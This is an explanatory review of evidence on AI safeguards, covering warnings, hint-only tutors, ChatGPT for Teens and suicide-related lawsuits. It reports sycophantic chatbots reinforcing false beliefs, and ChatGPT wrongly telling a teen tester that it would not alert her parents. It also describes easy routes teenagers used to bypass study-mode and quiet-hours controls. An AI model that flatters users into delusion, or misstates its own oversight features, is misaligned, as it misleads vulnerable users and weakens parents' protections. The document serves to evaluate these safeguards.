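Pip's advice weakened three of the biases but made the decoy effect about three times as large. The choice was between online access for $59 and print and online access for $125, with print access alone for $125 as the decoy. The decoy is obviously worse than the combined subscription, so it makes that subscription look like a bargain without improving it.

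BIT tested the AI, Pip, to find out what had gone wrong. When the decoy was present, Pip could correctly explain that it pushes people towards the expensive subscription, but then reinforce this bias by recommending that subscription as "the most logical choice". When there was no decoy, Pip could warn that the expensive option was a trick to influence the buyer, and this warning made the cheap option more attractive.

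The version of Pip that asked questions did not significantly reduce any of the four biases, but it made people's answers more consistent across two moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Greater consistency does not necessarily mean better answers, since people can have good reasons to treat the two cases differently. In these experiments, direct advice changed decisions more than reflection did, improving them when the advice was sound and making them worse when it was not.

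No group kept a measurable benefit after BIT took the AI away. When everyone made new decisions about gym membership and a cinema ticket, the groups did not differ significantly in the decoy effect or the sunk cost effect. A few minutes is a short time to learn a new habit, but this result gives employers no reason to assume that using the tool will help staff reason better without it.

The results are also less reliable than one might expect from 3,793 participants, because many people dropped out and the rates differed between groups. Of those who started, 94% finished without AI, 70% with advice on every question and 65% with the reflective version. BIT calculated that some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse if the people who left would have answered very differently from those who stayed. The scenarios, which included buying a magazine and missing a flight, were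 also hypothetical.

### People dislike extra steps

The drop-out rates in BIT's experiments support the most common objection to choice support, that people will not put up with it. Some participants probably left because they were tired of waiting up to ten seconds for each of Pip's answers. But users of a real product can leave too, for example by switching from an employer's assistant that prompts them for a written reason every time to a free chatbot that doesn't.

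Low ratings alone are a weak reason to drop a safeguard, because people can prefer the design that leads them to make more mistakes. The risk that users will switch to another tool is more serious, and it depends on who controls the alternatives. A university can require students to give reasons as part of an assignment, and a company can require a manager to give them before submitting a dismissal, whatever tool the manager used to decide. The provider of a public chatbot has less power to require reasons, because its users can more easily switch.

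The burden of writing reasons also depends on how often users have to do it. If each reason takes about 20 seconds, somebody who accepts 100 AI suggestions a day would spend more than half an hour writing them, and most of the reasons would soon be as empty as "worth adding". Twenty seconds would be trivial for a decision about someone's job, so an employer could require reasons only for decisions that are hard to undo.

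### People stop noticing warnings

Repetition also weakens a warning. On Twitter, people cancelled 11% of their replies the first time they saw the warning, and a smaller share each time it appeared again. People who triggered it five times or more cancelled their first flagged reply as often as people who triggered it once, and then became less responsive, so the decline was not just because the most abusive users saw the warning most often.

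Most of the AI trials lasted a single session, so they measured how people respond to something new. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* acknowledges that its disclaimer might stop working in long-term use, and suggests changing the wording or showing the disclaimer only when errors are especially likely.

Showing warnings only on doubtful answers requires software that can identify them, and that software will make mistakes. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 5% of its answers. A disclaimer on every answer is unnecessary 95% of the time, so users learn to ignore it. If software could flag a tenth of the answers and catch most of the errors, up to half of the warnings would be justified, and people would have more reason to read them. But they might also trust the other answers too much, because the lack of a warning could look like approval.

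The 6.4% reduction on Twitter is an average over all six weeks, including the repeated messages, so the message had some use even though its effect faded. But people may use an AI assistant at work for years, and none of these trials shows how much of the effect would remain after years of use.

### Choice support can steer people too

Supporters of choice support often say it is more respectful than a filter because it leaves the decision to the user. Critics reply that someone still chooses when to interrupt, what to ask and which answers to treat as doubtful, and that this can influence people without their noticing. Users can see a refusal, but someone who changes her mind after answering a few helpful questions will probably think she reached the new view herself.

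The trials give this objection some support. Highlighting uncertain words made people less willing to adopt good advice in full, although it blocked nothing. Pip shifted people's choice of subscription while explaining how a decoy manipulates buyers. In the investment experiment described earlier, the AI changed people's rankings of drug companies while regularly reminding them that the decision was theirs. Ghosh and colleagues asked people to check an AI's plan for hidden assumptions, but GPT-4o had written both the plan and the questions about it. A model that misses a problem in its plan may also leave it out of its questions, which could then direct people's attention away from the error.

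However, an interface without the questions would still influence people. A button that accepts all the suggestions at once, for example, makes acceptance the easiest choice. Every interface has to put something first, so designers can't avoid influencing users and should choose the influence that leads to better decisions.

Choice support also leaves users more room to disagree than a filter does. Twitter users sent most of their offensive replies unchanged after one extra click. A filter would have blocked those replies unless users found a way around it. This difference disappears if the extra steps are so burdensome that people give up, so anyone who uses them should measure how many people abandon the task as well as how many change their minds.

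When a question has a right answer, a trial can show whether an intervention helps people judge or just pressures them. It does this by measuring whether they get better at telling good advice from bad. The written reasons helped, because students rejected more flawed suggestions without rejecting more sound ones. A prompt that made people accept less of both would just be discouraging them from taking the AI's advice.

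No such test exists for a decision that turns on values, such as whether a reply is too rude to send or whom to dismiss, so the prompt needs more careful wording. A prompt that asks the manager which messages support her choice, and whether anyone was on leave, directs her to facts she can check. If it asks whether she has thought about what the dismissal will do to her colleague's family, it pressures her to choose someone else. An employer may have good reasons to ask that question too, but should admit that it is meant to influence her.

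## Limiting how the assistant helps: evidence from tutoring

A tutoring assistant can withhold its answer, whereas a manager who has to write a reason for her decision can still read the AI's suggestion while she writes. When a student brings it a question, the assistant asks what she has tried and gives her a hint. This restricts the output, as a filter does, but the purpose is to make the student do the reasoning rather than to block dangerous content, so it is closer to choice support. Developers usually impose the restriction through instructions to the model, without separate software to score its answers.

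Such a restriction succeeds if students can later do more without the AI. This matters for decisions too, because someone who can't do a calculation herself is unlikely to notice when an assistant gets it wrong.

### Hints and answers in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute maths sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam with no books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards grades.

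The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups for the practice period:

- The control group had textbooks and notes.
- The GPT Base group also had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions to help with the current problem.
- The GPT Tutor group had the same window and model, with instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution.

The school had already placed students in ordinary classes at random, and the main analysis left out honours classes, where it had not. The scores below are the control group's averages plus the estimated effect of each tool:

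| Average score out of 100 | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any AI available | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower than the control group in the exam. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its users scored about the same as the control group in the exam. The margin of error for that exam result runs from roughly 9% lower to 7% higher, so the tutor may still have done some harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that the experiment suggests, but does not establish, that a tutor's design can reduce the harm.

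Students misjudged these effects. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

### What the tutor's instructions contained

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints the instructions for both tools. GPT Base got a few lines, which told it to tutor the student through the problem and follow the student's instructions carefully. GPT Tutor got a much longer text, with rules such as these:

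- Ask students to show their work and say where they are stuck, and don't help until they have.
- Give as little information as possible at first, and more if the student still struggles.
- Never give the full solution, and ignore requests to override the rules.
- Tell students whether their answer is right, but ask them to explain it if they produced it without guidance.

The instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem, common mistakes, and advice on how to respond to them, all written by teachers. For one problem about parallel lines, one listed mistake was giving the slope of 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0 as 2 instead of 2/3.

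GPT Base had no such help, and when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor therefore differed from GPT Base both in withholding answers and in having the teachers' solutions, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of these two differences. A fourth group whose assistant had the solutions and was allowed to reveal them could have separated the effects.

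Bastani and colleagues think copying harmed students more than wrong answers did. If GPT Base's faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems resembling the practice problems it got wrong. Its reasoning errors lowered practice scores, but the researchers found no evidence that the errors affected exam scores.

Students with GPT Base also seem to have copied answers, since their most common message in the logs was "What is the answer?" Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem, and the number rose over the four sessions as they learned to ask for help with a step or try an answer themselves. The researchers called a conversation superficial if any of the student's messages only repeated the question or asked for the answer. By this strict measure, the vast majority of students used GPT Base superficially, while a much larger share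 of GPT Tutor conversations had no such messages. Some of the extra messages may not indicate extra thought, because GPT Tutor required students to show their work.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. A current model would solve most school maths problems without a teacher's notes, so the notes would probably matter less. But students are also more tempted to copy from an assistant that is nearly always right.

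### Correct answers can still do harm

In a more recent set of experiments, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of wrong answers. They recruited 1,222 people online in the United States to work on a series of fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 available and others alone. The researchers had given the model every problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more questions to do alone. Participants could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

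| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI and after no AI | Skipped, after AI and after no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The harm is probably smaller than the first result suggests. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could meet that threshold without knowing how to do fractions. The second experiment screened people with a pretest they took without AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that AI makes people do worse alone is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them give up.

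In the second experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and 27% said they had used it for hints or clarification. Those who used it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the 77% among people who never had AI. The two groups had similar pretest scores, but they chose how to use the assistant, so the hint users may just have cared more. Liu and colleagues did not test an assistant that gave only hints. They think the idea is worth testing but expect it to help only "at the margins", because people would still be tempted to get answers from another AI.

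People may also overestimate their own restraint. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a survey of 330 students, 65.6% said that when stuck they would most like hints so they could keep thinking, and 3.0% wanted the correct answer. Students have more reason to learn than people paid to do fractions online, which could explain some of the contrast with the 61%. But preferring hints is also easier in a survey than when the answer to an unfinished problem is one click away.

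A chess trial comes closer to testing the restriction by itself. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that 216 chess club members, about half of them aged 18 or younger, trained at home for 12 weeks. Poulidis explains in *Research platform overview* that everyone got the same automatic tips from the training app, but one group could also request help that revealed the solution. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Wharton's online magazine, performance improved by 30% in the group that could request help and by 64% in the group that could not. Better information can't explain this difference, because the group that improved less had access to more of it. INSEAD Knowledge adds that players with help on demand used it more over time even though they knew they relied on it too much, so a warning about overreliance would have told them nothing new.

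Unrestricted help does not always harm learning, however. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn a new topic with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. When asked how they had used AI, 46% of the students with access mentioned having concepts explained and 17% mentioned drafting text. A rule that withheld explanations from these students could have left them worse off. The Turkish students had a list of problems to finish for a grade, which gave them more reason to ask for answers than for explanations.

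### Students who can go elsewhere

The Turkish students could not switch from GPT Tutor to another chatbot, because their laptops opened directly on the tutor and a teacher and an assistant watched for anyone using other sites. Most students work without that supervision, so they can get around a tutor's restriction by switching chatbots as easily as they can get around a refusal.

ChatGPT's study mode guides students with questions and hints, but they can leave it with one click. Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) notes that they can do this during a conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* explains that the first version ran on custom instructions to the model and could behave inconsistently.

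In OpenAI's trial of study mode, students using it scored roughly 15% higher than the control group in microeconomics, but the difference in neuroscience was inconclusive, according to TechDefused, a technology news site. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* says the trial compared study mode with traditional methods. It therefore can't show whether study mode is better than ordinary ChatGPT, which students could use instead. A larger trial in Estonia involves nearly 20,000 students, but Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* noted in March 2026 that no long-term results had appeared.

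No published trial seems to have offered students both a restricted tutor and an unrestricted chatbot and recorded which they chose. The closest is *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026), which studied 132 students in an introductory programming course. Each student worked on three tasks with one of four assistants, all of which withheld complete solutions. Two gave brief explanations, and two only asked questions (the Socratic style). One assistant of each type could see the problem and the student's code.

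Although the researchers had told students to use the assigned assistant, 20 of the 132 (15%) admitted also using another chatbot. The rate was highest (23%) among students given the Socratic assistant that could see their code, but that group had only 30 students, so chance could explain the difference. Students also rated this assistant significantly lower than the others for helping them finish the tasks. Most of those who used another chatbot complained of inadequate guidance, and a few said the assistant went round in circles.

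The 15% may be too low. Eastwood and colleagues excluded students who never used the assigned assistant, so the figure leaves out anyone who went straight to ChatGPT. Other students may have used a second chatbot without admitting it. The trial also had no group with an unrestricted assistant, so it can't show how many students would have opened a second chatbot even without the restrictions.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence from ordinary courses. The trial covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics courses, between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers randomly chose which classes immediately got AI tools designed by their instructors and which waited a term. Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning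 before they got an answer. In exams taken without AI, the tools raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students. The margins of error are wide, running from almost no effect to more than half a standard deviation.

Unlike the Turkish sessions, these courses lasted a whole term, and students presumably had ordinary chatbots on their phones and laptops throughout. The tools helped anyway, but withholding answers may not be the reason. Instructors also built practice exams, role-plays and guides to the course material, and the trial was too small to compare these features. Among students who said what they valued, practice and exam preparation came up most often (49%), and some praised content tailored to their course. Only 2% mentioned support for critical thinking, including one who liked getting hints instead of immediate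 answers.

### When hints stop helping

Being stuck for a while can help a student learn, but a tutor that keeps asking questions eventually gives her a reason to leave. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,260 sessions with a chemistry tutor instructed never to solve the problem. Each additional message a student spent stuck lowered the odds that her next reply would be fully correct by about 13%. After a planned question failed, repeating it led to a correct reply 28% of the time, compared with 40% when the tutor addressed the student's mistake. Students who quit early had typically got stuck on repeated questions about concepts before reaching any calculation.

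The tutor's responses were not random, so some of this difference may come from the kinds of mistakes students had made. Still, human tutors supervising LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, in a British classroom trial noticed the same problem. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that they often had to step in because the model's questions continued after a student had lost patience. With that supervision, LearnLM appeared to prepare students for new problems better than human tutors did alone.

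If a tutor's instructions only forbid giving answers, it is likely to keep asking questions. Ahtisham and colleagues took 150 moments when students were stuck and replayed them to different versions of a tutor. The version without restrictions gave the answer about half the time. The version told only to withhold the answer asked another question every time, whatever the student had said. Instructions also need to include what the tutor should do after a hint fails, such as name the error and then work through one step. GPT Tutor's instructions, for example, let it reveal the next step if necessary.

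Hints that reveal more bring back some of the original problem, though. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) found that learners preferred hints that made the answer easier to find over hints that made them reflect. A tutor that reveals one step on request can reveal the whole solution to a student who keeps asking.

### When a restriction works even though users can leave

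A restriction can still do good if some people get around it. If 15% of GPT Tutor's users had switched to an unrestricted chatbot and then lost as many exam points as GPT Base users did, the average loss would have been about 1.2 points, compared with 5.4 if everyone had used GPT Base. This assumes that the students who switch are typical. If they are the ones who would have copied the most answers, the restriction mainly reaches students who needed it least.

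Limiting an assistant to hints has the best chance of working with people who want the skill and expect to need it without AI. A student preparing for a supervised exam has more reason to put up with hints than one who only needs to submit homework. Teachers can strengthen that reason by giving more weight to work done in class. Teaching students how to use AI may also help, because the lesson still applies when they switch to another chatbot. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning* reports that in a Chilean econometrics course, encouraging students to use a course assistant increased use without raising grades, whereas guidance on how to use it improved learning.

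Students are also more likely to keep using a restricted tool if it offers something the unrestricted one lacks, such as the instructor's own practice questions. They may then come back even after getting one answer elsewhere. A study mode that is just ordinary ChatGPT with the answers removed gives them less reason to stay.

These conditions are harder to meet at work. A trainee in a personnel department who will soon assess staff alone may accept an assistant that asks for her assessment of the evidence before giving its own. But a manager who must choose someone to dismiss by Friday wants the assistant to name someone and has no exam to prepare for, so requiring her to explain her decision in writing is more promising than giving her an assistant that only hints.

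## Protecting minors and people in crisis

When someone tells a chatbot that they want to die, its safeguards should withhold dangerous information and also get that person to seek help, such as by calling a helpline, seeing a doctor or telling a parent. Neither the provider nor an outside tester can easily observe that decision, because it takes place outside the conversation.

Protecting teenagers is harder still, because the provider first has to know which users are teenagers. ChatGPT is the most important case. In a 2026 survey, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned it, far more than mentioned any other consumer chatbot. The survey is cited in *ChatGPT for Teens* by Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families.

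### OpenAI's rules for teenagers and people in crisis

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in it if they give an age in that range or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Some of ChatGPT's other safeguards also cover adults.

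| Safeguard | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | The model suggests a helpline, a professional or a trusted adult | The model recognises the crisis |
| Routing | Software passes a sensitive conversation to a more careful model | The software recognises the subject |
| Age estimation | Software moves a suspected minor into ChatGPT for Teens | The account's activity looks like a minor's |
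| Parental controls | A parent sets hours of use and some content settings | Parent and teenager both agree to link their accounts |
| Alerts to parents | OpenAI tells a parent about a serious concern | The accounts are linked and OpenAI notices the danger |
| Trusted Contact | OpenAI alerts someone whom an adult user has chosen | The user set it up beforehand |
| Limits on companionship | The model avoids romantic language and claims to have feelings | The account is in teen mode and the model follows its training |

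In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system may switch to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, when a chat turns to sensitive and emotional topics (TechRadar, *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today*). Unlike a refusal, which may end the conversation, this routing keeps it going. The user may get a better reply, but only if the software detects that the conversation has become sensitive.

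OpenAI's software estimates age from how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how they use it and what age they have stated, according to *Our approach to age prediction*. Adults whom it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. It is harder to correct the error when a teenager is mistaken for an adult. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that only the teenager can verify their age, so a parent who spots the error has to persuade them to do it, and a teenager who prefers the adult version has no reason to agree. This is an argument for putting doubtful cases in teen mode, although more adults would then have to send a selfie to leave it.

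Parental controls also depend on the teenager's cooperation. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that a parent or teenager can propose linking their accounts, the other has to accept, and either can unlink them at any time. OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager unlinks them. Parents cannot read the conversations. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that such controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Teenagers in conflict with their parents are probably among the least likely to have linked accounts.

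Trained reviewers examine each case before OpenAI alerts a parent about self-harm or an eating disorder. The alert names the type of concern but leaves out the conversation. OpenAI warns that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some dangers. It can also notify parents if it permanently closes a linked account over conversations about violence.

An alert could lead a parent to get help that the teenager would never have asked for. It could also do harm if the parent is part of the problem. A teenager who knows about the alerts may confide in another chatbot instead of ChatGPT, or in nobody. Withholding the transcript reduces these risks but doesn't remove them.

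OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver to be alerted in a mental health crisis. According to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, reviewers aim to assess each case in under an hour, and the contact receives a general notice encouraging them to get in touch with the user. Someone who has never thought of themselves as at risk may not have named anyone by the time a crisis comes.

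OpenAI's limits on companionship are meant to stop teenagers from depending on ChatGPT in place of other people. The company wants the model to avoid encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings or consciousness. But a teenager who wants a companion can use another chatbot. xAI's Grok offers AI companions, and Common Sense Media (2026) criticised it for failing to identify users under 18 adequately.

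### The watchdog test of ChatGPT for Teens

On October 7, 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company could offer a safe version. Its testers had sent more than 4,000 prompts from accounts registered mostly to teenagers. They sent about half the prompts between July 13 and August 17 and half between August 25 and September 28, so they could compare ChatGPT before and after the teen version launched.

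The set included 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service. Common Sense Media then ran the prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and scored the answers:

| Content of the answers to the 201 prompts | Before the launch | After the launch |
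|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

At 74%, ChatGPT missed about one in four cases where the psychiatrists wanted a referral. The fall from 77% is about six prompts, so it could be due to chance. Hotline referrals fell more overall, but the change varied widely by subject. The share of answers that named a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use.

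The teen version may not have caused these changes. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between the two test periods, and it did not calculate how often its scorers agreed. The September figures still describe the answers testers received from the teen version.

After the launch, the share of ChatGPT's answers to the 201 prompts that included a question also fell, from nearly all to 13%. The questions had usually checked whether the user was in immediate danger. Without them, the model has less of the context it needs to judge how urgent a case is. The answers were also about half as long but harder to read. On matched prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the average reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

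Referring everyone would not solve the problem. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's answers included one. Some of these referrals may have been sensible if they only suggested seeing a doctor. But teenagers who keep seeing referrals they don't need may stop reading them, as Twitter users became less responsive to repeated warnings.

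The expert reviewers found much of the content of ChatGPT's answers clinically sound. ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm or dangerous dieting, and it refused every romantic or sexual role-play that the testers proposed. But it still described preferences and feelings of its own, and most of its answers to 168 prompts about relationships and growing up were functionally the same as before the launch.

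### Alerts, age checks and study hours in the test

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Posing as teenagers, they openly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. None of these parent accounts received an alert. In the main test, two other teenage accounts, which the testers had used to discuss such subjects for weeks, triggered two alerts each. Before the launch, the alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, they came within an hour of the testing on those subjects.

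Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history and not on how serious a single conversation is. OpenAI gave the group another explanation, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. In KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, an Associated Press story, the company added that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were fully active, "making their findings inaccurate".

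Common Sense Media found that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stands by its interpretation. The conversations on accounts linked for too short a time can't show how OpenAI judges severity, so the test provides less evidence than it first appears to. Two of the four fictional teenagers also had eating disorders, and alerts on that subject began only on September 10, partway through the second test period. Testers could settle the dispute by repeating the conversations on accounts that had been linked for a week and used only for homework.

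Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts after a worrying evening may get no alert that night. OpenAI's objection also applies only to the alerts, not to the referral figures. KSL notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. If anything, this funding gives it a reason to be lenient, although a watchdog also gains attention from a harsh verdict.

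ChatGPT told one tester that it wouldn't contact the user's parents, although parental alerts were switched on for that account. A teenager who believed this might say more than she would otherwise, and an alert could then feel like a betrayal. If she knew about the alerts, she could at least decide whether to talk to ChatGPT or someone else.

The age estimate did not work in the test either. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about subjects such as middle school and summer camp, and even said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never moved the accounts into teen mode. A week may be too short for software that considers patterns of use over time, but OpenAI could act sooner on a stated age of 13, which is much stronger evidence than the hours at which somebody chats.

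The controls on homework were easy to get around. Parents can set study hours, during which new chats start in study mode, but a teenager could leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from the message. Outside study hours, ChatGPT reminded testers about study mode in 91% of attempts to get an assignment done, but it completed the assignment in all 80 attempts. Before the launch, it had completed the assignment in about 80% of attempts. Quiet hours, which block ChatGPT altogether, were harder to get around, but changing the device's time zone worked.

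Working with a Stanford Medicine laboratory, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people. The companies have since updated their models.

### Whether anyone sought help

Like the watchdog, developers mostly measure how often a model's answers meet a standard. OpenAI now includes evaluations for under-18s in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. These evaluations test models against teen-specific standards in difficult cases involving self-harm, eating disorders, violence and other subjects. A provider can use such scores to see whether a new model refers users less often than the old one, but not whether any user followed the referral.

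Without that information, it is hard to say whether ChatGPT's answers became better or worse for teenagers after the launch. The watchdog's figures imply that, of every 1,000 teenagers in crisis, about 100 fewer would see a hotline and 70 more would read advice to tell an adult. If 5% of those who see a hotline contact it and 20% of those who read the advice talk to an adult, five fewer teenagers would contact a hotline and 14 more would talk to an adult. If the rates were reversed, 20 fewer would contact a hotline and only three or four more would talk to an adult. These rates are invented, but they show that the same scores could mean the answers became better or worse.

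A provider could record whether users tap a helpline's number, but this would miss those who call from another phone or wake a parent, and it would count those who tap and hang up. Helplines could ask callers what led them to call, though some who mention the chatbot would have called anyway. A referral may also have effects that neither method measures, such as reassuring one user that help is available or making another feel that the chatbot wants to get rid of them. The watchdog's test could not measure any of this because its testers were not in crisis.

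People who seek help from a helpline benefit only if someone answers and they find the call useful. Providers therefore shouldn't treat a higher referral rate as evidence that they have prevented deaths. They still have good reason to include a helpline number when someone talks about suicide, because it takes a few seconds to read and could matter a great deal.

### Conversations that strengthen false beliefs

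Some people in crisis describe a secret plot or a great discovery without asking for anything dangerous, and the chatbot agrees with them. Ending the answer with a helpline number may do little if the rest confirms the belief.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) examines this problem with a mathematical model and no human participants. The model's user is an ideal Bayesian, who adjusts their confidence in a belief exactly as far as the evidence justifies. Even this user can become increasingly confident in a false belief when talking to a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to agree with whatever the user thinks.

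The paper considers reducing the chatbot's false statements and warning users that it is sycophantic. Both remedies can lower the risk, in some cases to slightly above the level with an impartial chatbot, but neither removes it. Even with a fact-checking filter, a chatbot can support a false belief by mentioning only the true facts that fit it. The warning is a form of choice support, and in the paper's model even a perfect reasoner who receives it remains at some risk.

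A model like this can show that careful reasoning doesn't always protect people, but not how often real people develop delusions, because its results depend on assumptions about the user and the chatbot. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people felt more certain they were in the right after talking to a flattering AI. This makes the mechanism more plausible, although the participants were discussing everyday quarrels. Both results suggest that providers should make chatbots less likely to agree too readily, instead of relying on users to discount the flattery.

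The test of ChatGPT for Teens included conversations about psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 64% to 32% after the launch. In one conversation, a tester described serious symptoms, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget the symptoms. ChatGPT deleted them from its memory but recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to treat such a request as a possible sign of danger, since the deleted information could have helped the model recognise a later crisis.

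### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On August 26 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco for wrongful death, negligence and product liability (*Raine v. OpenAI*, 2025). There is no neutral source of evidence about the case yet, so the account below relies on claims each side has made in litigation.

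The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and drew him "deeper into a dark and hopeless place" when a trusted person might have encouraged him to get professional help (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post on safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. It introduced parental controls about a month later.

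OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unauthorised use", and argues that he broke its terms, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. It also claims that he told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that people he had turned to for help had ignored him. OpenAI says the complaint quotes his conversations selectively, and has given the court more of them under seal.

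Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing". He objected that OpenAI was accusing Raine of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The argument that a user violated the terms of service is a poor guide to designing a safeguard, whatever its force in court. A 16-year-old who is thinking about suicide is unlikely to read the terms before writing to a chatbot. If he did and obeyed them, he would never send the message that might prompt the model to refer him to a helpline. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to people in crisis, so the company evidently expects to receive such messages.

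To resolve the dispute over whether ChatGPT contributed to Raine's death, a court would have to consider what he would have decided if it had answered differently or ended the conversation. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant but don't settle the question, because someone already at risk may be more easily influenced by a bad answer and may also benefit more from a good one.

In San Francisco Superior Court's February 3 order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the Raines' case with 11 other lawsuits. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused all the cases until a judge was appointed to manage them together. The petition for coordination alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT with features that made users psychologically dependent, including a memory for intimate details and a tendency to affirm their emotions.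 The litigation could last for years. By July 24 there were about two dozen lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

Newer lawsuits also concern alerts. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Under OpenAI's current rules, an alert could have reached them only if their account was linked to his.

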